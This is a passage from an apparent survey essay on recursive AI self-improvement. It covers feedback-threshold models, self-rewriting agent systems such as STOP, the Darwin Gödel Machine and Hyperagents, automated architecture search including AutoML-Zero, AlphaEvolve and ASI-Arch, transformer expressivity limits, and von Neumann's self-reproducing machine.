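A better reply to the example of chips is that density kept doubling for decades because the number of researchers grew along with the difficulty. AI that can do research adds to the supply of researchers, so progress depends on how fast it adds to that supply compared with how fast the problems get harder. The example of chess also depends on the scale of measurement. A lead of 400 rating points means a tenfold advantage in expected results, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating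 a fixed opponent.

Thorstad's other main objection is that progress has bottlenecks outside the software. If AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Even if AI does 80% of the work instantly, the project goes only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. AI research has to wait for chips and long training runs, and other fields have to wait for real-world results. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

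AI might also shorten the slow part by choosing more informative experiments, replacing some of them with simulations or designing better chips. This is plausible for training runs, since a better method may need far less computing power, but it would help less with studying a drug's long-term effects. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong reason to doubt that everything would speed up together, but a weaker reason to think that AI research would stall.

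Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these considerations in a mathematical model. It measures capability by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale, and defines a number that plays a similar role to $r$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI capability would raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, shortages of computing power and other obstacles, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a gain would make research 6% more productive, half of that benefit remains, and further progress becomes 2% harder, then $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.5 and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If progress instead becomes 4% harder, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 0.75 and they shrink.

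The number can change as research advances. Burtsev models a research approach with an upper limit of 1 on capability $x$. Difficulty rises as $x$ nears that limit, following $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$. If the surviving feedback $\chi a$ stayed at 5, gains would amplify one another until $x$ reached 0.6 and fade after that. An explosion could therefore begin and then end on its own, unless someone found a new approach with a higher limit.

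### Growth and cognitive evolution

The formula for $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ doesn't include the speed of progress. Extra researchers and computers can make AI improve faster without making it any better at improving AI. In the simpler arithmetic, a loop that starts with a gain of 100 points and has $r = 0.5$ has gained almost 194 points after five rounds, but its total never reaches 200. A loop that starts with one point and has $r = 1.1$ has gained only about six points after five rounds, but it passes 200 after 32. An observer in the early rounds would probably worry about the first loop, although the second eventually gains more.

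An AI's improvement can be fast and self-amplifying without being cognitive evolution. An AI might find ways to train models with fewer computing steps, then use the freed computing power to run more copies of itself, which find further reductions. Its gains might amplify one another for years while every model represented the world in the same way. Conversely, a single reorganisation could change what a system can learn even if it led to no further ones. DreamCoder's library brought new problems within its reach, although its cycle of waking and sleeping never improved.

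Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, similarly distinguishes some possible results of recursive self-improvement. The process could fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI of the same kind. If it took off, it could produce a "supercharged" version of today's AI that proved theorems and broke into computers far more easily. It could also produce AI that conceived of the world in a fundamentally different way, so that people could no more follow its decisions than a dog could advise its owner on which country to move to. He says he doesn't know how anyone would argue that one of these is more likely than another.

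He also gives an example of good performance without a good way of representing things. An alien intelligence might correctly predict the result of every experiment in Newtonian mechanics, yet have so little intuition for the subject that it never thought of the wheel. By the tests used here, a change that gave the alien that intuition would count as cognitive evolution even if the accuracy of its predictions didn't change.

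### Three systems that rewrite their own programs

Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels, defining the familiar terms more narrowly than usual. Self-modification covers only changes that improve nothing, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to avoid detection. Self-improvement tunes a program to its task, but it is unlikely to replace the underlying method and soon brings diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement must also be able to replace the method entirely, more than once. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but adding memory chips would not.

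In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the third level. He supposes that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns. This supposition makes the third level hard to recognise, because a system with $r = 0.9$ and one with $r = 1.1$ may both replace their own methods and look alike for many rounds. Counting both as recursive and measuring $r$ separately is more useful.

Three experimental systems come close to the third level. All of them keep a language model's weights fixed and change the program around the model.

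| System | What it may rewrite | What stays fixed | How it selects changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | The program that improves other programs | The model, the test problems and their scoring | Keeps the improver whose results score best |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A coding agent's instructions, tools and way of working | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the procedure that suggests changes | Archives working versions and favours high scorers with few offspring |
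| Hyperagents (2026) | The agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | Much the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine |

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) starts with a short program, called an improver, that takes another program and a way of scoring it. The improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a program, Eric Zelikman and colleagues gave it its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a set of problems. With GPT-4, STOP wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as making random changes and gradually becoming stricter about which to keep.

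Zelikman and colleagues then tested an evolved improver on five kinds of problem it had not practised on. On one, which asks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, its solutions scored about 75%, against about 21% for those of the original improver. On another, the advantage was less than two points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, note that the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that a system needs some intelligence before it can usefully apply that intelligence to itself.

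The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. The Darwin version tests changes instead. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, and a fixed procedure shows a language model the agent's code and a record of how it handled a programming task. The language model suggests one general improvement, worded as a request to a software engineer, and the agent carries out the request on its own code. If the new version still works, it joins the archive with its test score.

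After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for producing several solutions and choosing among them. The best agent also outperformed the first when both used a different language model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, it solved 33% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 23% for the first agent.

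The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because its task and its method of self-improvement are both programming. Practising poetry would not teach an agent to edit its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program, where the meta agent changes both. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to the language model, and the meta agent has little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

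The system chooses which agents to modify partly at random. It gives agent $i$, which has a score of $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working offspring, a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{mid})}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_{mid}$ is the average of the three best scores. Suppose this average is 0.60. An agent that scores 0.60 and already has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.50 and has none gets 0.27. The weaker agent is more likely to be the next parent, which keeps open lines of development that a strict contest would have closed.

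On Polyglot, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Zhang and colleagues also had the system predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and write the reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
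| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The robot task was a fair test of transfer. The agents practised writing rewards that made the robot walk forward, and were then tested on writing rewards that made it raise its body as high as possible. Agents from the full system almost always got the robot to jump, while those from the hand-adapted system often only got it to stand tall.

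The paper scores should be read with more caution because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. A coin toss would have got about half of a balanced set right, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the answer format. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted one is not statistically significant in either task. The clearest finding is that an editable meta agent can do about as well as a person who adapts the system by hand.

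An evolved scaffold also has to do better than the same computing power would do without it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that much cheaper alternatives do as well as systems that evolve programs, or better. The best scaffold was a hand-written one that asked the model several times and took the most common answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 87% of the studies they examined compared their system with some baseline, but only 37% gave the baseline the same budget.

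Scores on the practice tasks can overstate an evolved scaffold's improvement as well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite the Mendel Gödel Machine, a related system, whose accuracy rose by more than 42 points on the tasks that guided its evolution but by a smaller, still useful 10 and 13 points on two other sets of software problems.

### Two improvers, one starting point

A better final agent doesn't prove that the improver got better. Suppose two agents both score zero, but one only needs to print its answers in the right format. An improver might add 80 points to that agent and 10 to the other. If the first improver worked on the harder agent and its successor on the easier one, the successor would look far better even if the two improvers were identical. Comparisons can also hide an improver's progress, because gains may shrink as an agent approaches the maximum score.

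The remedy is the swap test. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver identical copies of the same starting system, allow both the same budget, and compare what they produce on tasks that played no part in selecting changes. If $g(s, I)$ is the average gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$, the later improver $I'$ is better from that starting point when

$$g(s, I') > g(s, I)$$

The test is like the test of range for cognitive evolution, but it compares improvers instead of learners. It also checks whether recursion is effective, as Duan and colleagues use the term, or only structural.

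Several teams have tested whether an AI can improve the process that improves it. The MetaRSI team made two copies of one program, then improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated version. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The AIDE² team compared an improver that their system had discovered with one that people had engineered. Over three runs each, the discovered improver averaged 0.780 and the engineered one 0.782, a result the team reported as inconclusive.

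The MetaRSI result doesn't mean that $r$ was about 1.5, because in an ordinary run the updated improver would start from a system that had already improved, where further gains are usually harder to find. Researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many rounds to show that improvers keep getting better, and would also have to count the total cost.

Hyperagents describes a swap test in which meta agents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards built task agents for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent was kept fixed for 50 rounds. Starting from the same task agent, the original meta agent produced a median gain of 0.0, and the evolved ones produced 0.620. Transferring an evolved task agent without its meta agent gave a gain of only 0.100, so most of the benefit came from the meta agent.

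Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to two habits the meta agents had developed. They kept a record of how each version performed, and they wrote notes about what had gone wrong and what to try next. In one note, an agent wrote that a version was too harsh on papers and proposed combining that version's critical reasoning with the better balance of a later one. Agents in later rounds read these notes before making changes.

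This is a lasting change in the flow of information, and it altered what the system could learn to do in a given number of rounds in a field it had not practised. That makes it a better candidate for cognitive evolution than anything in the self-training experiments, though a modest one. Grading a proof is similar to judging a paper, since both require a verdict on a document in a fixed format. The first grading agent again scored zero because of its format, so the evolved meta agents may have succeeded partly by fixing the format. The same number of rounds may also require different amounts of computing.

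The head start didn't last either. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, systems that started with the evolved versions reached 0.640 and systems that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier runs had learned something useful about improvement, but a new run could apparently learn something equally good.

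Evidence of this quality is rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the research site arXiv up to 17 October 2026 for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 90 experimental studies that described their own systems this way. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to select changes, and 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs of the loop. The other 78% give little indication of whether a second run would have succeeded.

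An AI assistant did most of the initial classification, and a human check of a random sample suggests it was too generous. Among the 22 studies of this kind in the sample, the shares were 45% and 14%.

Twenty-six of the studies claimed that the improver itself had got better. They supported the claim with these comparisons:

| Comparison | Studies | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same start, matched budget | 4 | Whether the later improver is better |
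| The same, with no stated matched budget | 3 | The same, unless the budgets differed |
| Changing improver against a frozen one, over a whole run | 7 | Whether letting the improver change is worthwhile |
| Some other comparison | 9 | Usually the value of another part of the system |
| None | 3 | Nothing about the improver |

Three of the four matched comparisons favoured the later improver, and STOP's result depended on the model. These counts describe what researchers reported, so an improver that wasn't given a swap test might have passed one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted Hyperagents among the works without a clean swap test because an earlier version of that paper moved the task agent and the meta agent together. The November 2026 version separates them.

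### Loops inside AI companies

An AI company improves its models using existing models, researchers and a great deal of hardware, and nobody can rerun the whole company from the same starting point. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies report about themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" covers work done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

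Despite this steep rise, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. Part of the reason is that the slower parts of the process limit how fast the whole can go. If the work that Claude leads had once taken 26% of the total time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with the remaining work. But the pace can't double until the whole process takes half as long, including the time people spend choosing problems and waiting for training runs.

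Many of the steps in improving an AI system are no longer hard to automate. Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and it did so from a single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried many and apparently made some progress. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it, mainly because his ordinary user account provided so little computing power. The trial shows that an AI can run the loop of training and improving a model without help, but it provides little evidence about whether that loop would ever produce a model better than the system running it.

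To find that out, researchers would have to estimate how strongly gains in AI feed back into research. Burtsev reports that Cunningham and colleagues derived a threshold closely related to $\mathcal{R}_{AI} = 1$ from economic elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Either approach requires a company to measure how much a better model raises the productivity of later research and how much harder that research has become, which benchmark scores and the share of code written by AI don't show.

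The time it takes to develop a new model also matters. In Burtsev's model, when research is very fast, small gains can't grow faster than $\ln(\mathcal{R}_{AI})/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the delay before an improvement leads to better research. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a gain takes at least ten months to double. A company could therefore be past the threshold for some time before anyone could distinguish its growth from ordinary fast progress.

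Measurements at a single company could also miss feedback between companies, which publish research, copy one another's ideas and use one another's tools. Suppose each of two companies has a value of 0.7 from its own work and gains a further 0.4 from the other's. Neither would pass the threshold alone, but in Burtsev's model their combined value would be 1.1, and their gains would amplify each other.

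## Automated search for new architectures

Self-rewriting agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine change the program around a language model but not the model itself. Other systems search for better network architectures. If some architecture would give a successor a different kind of mind, such a search might find it before any engineer does.

### A problem inside a problem

An automated search has three parts. The search space is the set of all designs it can propose, the search method decides which to try next, and the evaluation gives each one a score. When the designs are neural networks, researchers call this neural architecture search and write the problem as

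$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{held-out}}\big(a, \theta^{*}(a)\big), \qquad \theta^{*}(a) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(a, \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, $\theta^{*}(a)$ denotes the weights of design $a$ after training, and each $L$ is an average error. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The outer problem is to choose the design whose trained weights give the smallest error on held-out data (examples not used in training).

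Suppose a network has 20 layers and engineers allow six operations in each. That gives $6^{20}$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$, possible designs. If training one took an hour, trying them all on a single machine would take about 400 billion years, so every practical method tries a tiny fraction of them and judges each by a short training run on a small network. A better search method can find better combinations of the six operations, but finding a design that uses any other operation requires a wider search space.

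In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one neural network to generate descriptions of others. They trained each described network to classify small photographs and used its accuracy as a reward for the first network. They trained 12,800 networks this way on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The best design had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a comparable human design.

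*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports that better search spaces then cut the hardware needed for comparable searches from hundreds of GPUs to one in about two years. It also reports that advanced search methods from that period often did only slightly better than picking designs at random from the same space. Most of the credit belonged to the people who had filled those spaces with components they already knew to be good.

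### Building a learning algorithm from arithmetic

Real and colleagues tried to remove that head start with AutoML-Zero, which builds whole learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations of the kind taught by the end of high school, such as multiplying a number by a vector. Each candidate is a program with three functions. *Setup* prepares a small memory, *Predict* turns an input into an answer, and *Learn* changes the memory after seeing the correct answer. All three begin empty. In each cycle, the search picks some programs at random, copies the best of them with a small random change, and deletes the oldest program.

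Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Random search found one acceptable algorithm in ten million for the simple task of fitting a straight-line relationship, even with the space narrowed to help. Evolution was five times as efficient on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. When the search was restricted to relevant operations, evolution produced a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight affects the error.

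With the restrictions lifted, the main experiments ran on 10,000 processor cores, typically for five days. The best algorithm correctly sorted small photographs into two classes 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. It had evolved several techniques that researchers already used, including averaging the weights over the course of training. Evolution also adapted algorithms to the amount of training data. It added random noise, a known protection against memorising, in 8 of 30 runs when each algorithm had only 80 training examples, but never when each had 800.

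These results show that a search can find a learning algorithm from scratch, not just a network layout. But researchers already knew the algorithms it found, and the two-layer network it beat was far from the best available in 2020. The search space was also narrower than its basic building blocks suggest. Programs handled one example at a time and had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a many-layered network separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge that the space could not represent convolution, which was crucial to the best image classifiers of the time.

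### Editing programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to edit programs rather than changing them at random, which usually breaks them. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The system gives a language model some earlier versions with their scores and prompts it for an edit. It then runs and scores the edited program and stores the result for use in later prompts. The marked parts can define a neural network, and in one of the paper's illustrative examples the language model adds layers to an image classifier.

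AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with $7^2 = 49$. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It used thousands of samples from its language models, where its predecessor FunSearch had used millions, although scoring a single candidate could take around 100 hours of computing.

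AlphaEvolve also improved the software that trains its own language model, Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system's algorithms were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. This is self-improvement in a loose sense, since a better Gemini can make AlphaEvolve better. But the faster code computes the same results, so Gemini's network architecture did not change.

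Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic score, which excludes problems that require experiments by hand. Writing the score can also be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert mathematicians who worked with the system spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions, so some of the discovery happened before the search began.

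### Language models as network designers

ASI-Arch, a system from Shanghai, uses language models to search for new network architectures. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each word with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work, but the summary loses detail. DeltaNet, a linear attention design, calculates what its summary would have predicted for each new item and stores a correction.

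In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started the ASI-Arch system from the DeltaNet architecture and gave it about 150 notes on 100 research papers, fixed training data and a set of tests. One language model proposed designs and wrote the code, another corrected faults, and a third analysed the results to guide later proposals. Each design's score gave equal weight to its training error, its test results and a language model's rating of its quality.

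The system tried 1,773 designs on networks with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights and counted 105 as better than any previous design in the comparison. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours.

The best of the five designs averaged 52.01% on fourteen tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. The five gained an average of 0.77 points on tests that had guided the search and 0.29 points on six new tests.

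The five also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory. Every network trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text if given the same computing time as the others, which might have closed part of the gap.

Few of the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs appear to be original, although Xu and colleagues call the system a move from automated optimisation to automated innovation. They had a language model trace each design's ideas to research papers, to the system's earlier experiments or to neither. Only 10.1% of the ideas in all the designs were traced to neither, and the share fell to 6.6% in the best 105. Those designs relied mainly on gates, which control how much of a signal passes, and on convolutions, both of which engineers had used for decades. The designs can still be valuable, since most human designs also combine old parts.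 Rules that the system extracted from its results also improved three other families of network by 0.14 to 2.05 points.

They also found that the number of record designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. This is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds, because a count of designs that pass a fixed mark would rise steadily even if the best design had stopped improving. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it is probably another account of the same search, not a replication.

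### A team of sixteen agents

The most advanced published successor uses GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) gave each of sixteen copies a background in a different field. The agents kept private notes and shared their results. They started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent human design, and could change how the network stored, corrected and retrieved information. The researchers fixed the number and width of the layers, the training data and the amount of computing per candidate. Each candidate's training steps could take at most 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.

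The team had 80 turns, in which it trained and tested 63 designs. GDN2 stores information in a matrix, and what it retrieves depends on the query. One agent added a vector that contributes the same information to every query. Another agent, with a background in adaptive filtering, adjusted the size of the corrections. A later version corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved word prediction but worsened performance on common sense and retrieval. An agent then reversed the order, so the vector absorbed the shared part of the error and the matrix learned only the rest. Liu and colleagues named the result Context-First DeltaNet.

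Its advantage was smaller on tests that differed more from the ones that guided the search. The table gives retrieval scores, which measure how well a network finds a fact placed in a long text.

| Retrieval test | GDN2 | Context-First DeltaNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick version during the search, 150 million weights | 28.9% | 50.0% | 21.1 points |
| Full version, 150 million weights | 25.8% | 29.8% | 4.0 points |
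| Full version, 1.3 billion weights | 66.9% | 67.3% | 0.4 points |

At the larger size, the new design still did best in every category. It beat the best of three human designs by 0.6 points on common sense and 0.2 points on retrieval from real documents. Gains that small can be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

The scoring criteria also affected which designs the search found. When Liu and colleagues scored designs only on word prediction, the winning design did much better than the original search's winner on one word-prediction test, but worse on the other and worse on common sense and retrieval.

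### What has reached large models

No AI company has publicly said that a system like ASI-Arch designed the architecture of one of its leading models. This is weak evidence that no company has used one this way, because companies now publish little about how their models work. Smaller products of automated search are already in wide use. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched for a better activation function, the simple formula a network applies to each signal between layers. They called the best one they found Swish, though other researchers had already proposed it by hand. Many large language models, including Meta's Llama, contain a version of it.

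Search has also shaped the layout of whole models, mostly to save money. The chipmaker NVIDIA used a method called Puzzle to look for cheaper replacements for individual layers of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and in 2025 released a faster model with 253 billion weights. The Japanese company Sakana AI says its ShinkaEvolve system found a better rule, applied during training, for spreading work among the specialised parts of a model. Sakana's plans include, at a later stage, AI agents that write and check the code of their own underlying architectures.

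*From AGI to ASI* attributes most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Automated search could therefore contribute a great deal to capability growth through small improvements, even if it never finds a new kind of network.

### When architecture makes a difference of kind

Mathematical results show that some changes in architecture alter which problems a network can solve at all. Suppose a network must work out the final order of five cups in a row from a list of swaps. A person would follow the swaps one by one, but a transformer that must answer immediately has only a fixed number of layers. If it has 100 layers and the list has 10,000 swaps, it can't use a separate layer for each swap.

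It could take a shortcut by working out the combined effect of swaps one and two, of three and four, and so on, then combining those results in pairs. Each round halves the number of results, and 14 rounds are enough for 10,000 swaps because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. But any fixed number of rounds is too few for a long enough list.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of its input, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. Simple circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most theorists believe the cups problem lies outside this class, but nobody has proved it.

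The limit matters little for cups if the network has learned the shortcut, because 100 layers would then be enough to handle any list it would ever receive. Other problems, such as predicting what an arbitrary program will have done after a given number of steps, have no known shortcut of this kind, so the shortage of layers is a serious obstacle for them.

Writing out intermediate steps largely removes it. After each swap, the model can write the new order of the cups and read it back before the next one, so no single step is hard. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer allowed a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A logarithmic number of steps adds little. In the same year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a problem equivalent to the cups, and shallow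 ones did far better when they wrote out their steps, with no change to the network architecture.

This makes the transformer a poor example of a mind limited by its architecture. Letting it write out intermediate steps before answering expanded what it can in principle compute far more than anything ASI-Arch found, but the model still has to learn which steps to write.

Adding recurrence to the network has a similar effect. If it can pass a signal through the same layers repeatedly, with slightly more repetitions for longer inputs, the cups problem comes within its power. But the details of the recurrence matter. Imagine a memory that holds a single number $h$ and has to record whether a text contains an odd or even number of 1s. It can start at $h = 1$ and apply

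$$h \leftarrow -h$$

whenever a 1 arrives. In the standard DeltaNet, the corresponding multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink what is in memory but never reverse its sign. In 2024 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved that networks of this kind, with limited precision, can't solve the odd-or-even problem for texts of every length. Allowing multipliers between −1 and 1 lets them solve it, at almost no extra cost.

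People made that change by hand, with one small edit to a formula. Networks with the wider range of multipliers did about as well on ordinary language tests as those with the original range. A search that scored designs only on such tests would have been unlikely to keep the change, even though it made a new class of problems solvable.

### Applying the four tests

A new architecture usually starts with fresh weights, so the test of range compares two untrained networks. This makes the test unusually easy to run, because researchers already give competing designs the same training and compare what they learn.

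| Change | Performance | Units | Flow | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's faster training code | Same results, sooner | Same | Same | Same |
| AutoML-Zero's best algorithm | Better than a small hand-made network | Unknown | Changed | Slightly changed |
| ASI-Arch's best design | About one point better | Unknown | Changed | Slightly changed |
| Context-First DeltaNet | Slightly better at the larger size | Unknown | Changed | Slightly changed |
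| DeltaNet with negative multipliers | Similar on language tests | New | Same | Changed |

The "slightly changed" entries are generous. They rest on differences in what two designs learned from equal training, but nearly all the tests resembled those used to select the new design. The retrieval tests on real documents are a better guide because Liu and colleagues did not use them during the search. On those tests, the new design beat GDN2 by 0.9 points, which is better described as more efficient learning than as a new ability to learn.

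The AI systems that designed the networks did not change either. GPT-6 Astra designed a network with 1.3 billion weights that could not have done the research itself, and none of these experiments used a discovered design to build the model that ran the next search. They show AI improving AI technology, but not yet an AI system improving itself.

### Fixed spaces and fixed scores

Critics object that even the widest of these searches depends on people, who choose the search space and how results are scored. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as mimicking natural selection, but with a fitness measure that the user typically supplies. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), a language model proposes architectures, but the task, the evaluator and the reported measure stay fixed.

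Evolution also worked within a fixed space. Living things have used nearly the same genetic code and chemistry for billions of years, and natural selection still produced nervous systems as different as a hydra's and a human's. This is a good answer to the objection about the search space, because a programming language can express at least as much as chemistry can. People can also delegate part of the choice of space, as in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), where a language model defines the search space and a conventional method then searches it.

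Letting a language model choose the designs restricts the search in a different way. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that language models tend to propose a narrow set of patterns from their training data, and ASI-Arch's low share of original ideas is consistent with that. The paper proposes having an algorithm choose varied directions and using the language model only to fill in details.

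The reply is much weaker when applied to the score. In natural selection, what helps an organism survive changes as its surroundings and competitors change, partly because of what earlier organisms did. An architecture search applies the same tests throughout, and its filters can exclude unexpected designs. ASI-Arch immediately discards any design whose training error falls more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the design gives the network access to the answers. That assumption is usually sensible, but the rule would also discard a real improvement of that size.

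Training time makes the problem worse. AutoML-Zero could search a very wide space because each core tested thousands of tiny programs a second. Large networks take far longer to train, so researchers judge designs by training small networks briefly, which may not show what a larger network with the same design could learn. Researchers could reduce this weakness without widening the search space by basing part of each design's score on how well a trained network learns an unfamiliar subject. Each evaluation would take longer, but the search would favor designs that can learn a wider range of subjects.

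## Access to its own workings

GPT-6 Astra didn't need to know how it works to design small networks, but a system that redesigns itself might need that knowledge. Some theorists think that unlimited improvement requires a self-model, an internal representation of how the system works that it can use to predict or alter its own behaviour.

### A machine that builds a copy of itself

In the late 1940s von Neumann wondered why machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and sometimes have more complex descendants. He answered that machines below the critical size mentioned earlier can build only simpler ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call this his complexity threshold. By complexity von Neumann meant how difficult the things a machine can do are, rather than how intricate it is.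 He never defined complexity precisely, but was sure the threshold had to do with self-reproduction.

He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. It has four components:

1. A *constructor* builds any machine from a coded description of it.
2. A *copier* duplicates a description without interpreting it.
3. A *controller* tells the constructor and copier when to act.
4. A *tape* holds a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

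The controller first has the copier duplicate the description. The constructor then follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the original controller attaches the duplicate description to the new machine and releases the machine.

Von Neumann used the tape both as instructions to follow and as a pattern to copy, so the description on it did not have to include a description of itself, which would include another, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, though he worked out his scheme before anyone knew DNA's structure.

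The machine can also carry an extra component that does some other job and is described on the tape. If a random error changes that part of the description, the offspring inherits a changed component. An error in the constructor's description would probably leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Such machines can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so their descendants can become more complex without any machine planning an improvement.

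### Programs with access to their own text

Self-reproduction has a simple counterpart in software, a program that prints its own text. The same trick works in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The words in quotation marks correspond to the tape, and the words before them to the machine.

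The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, his second recursion theorem. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. Then there is a program $e$ for which

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

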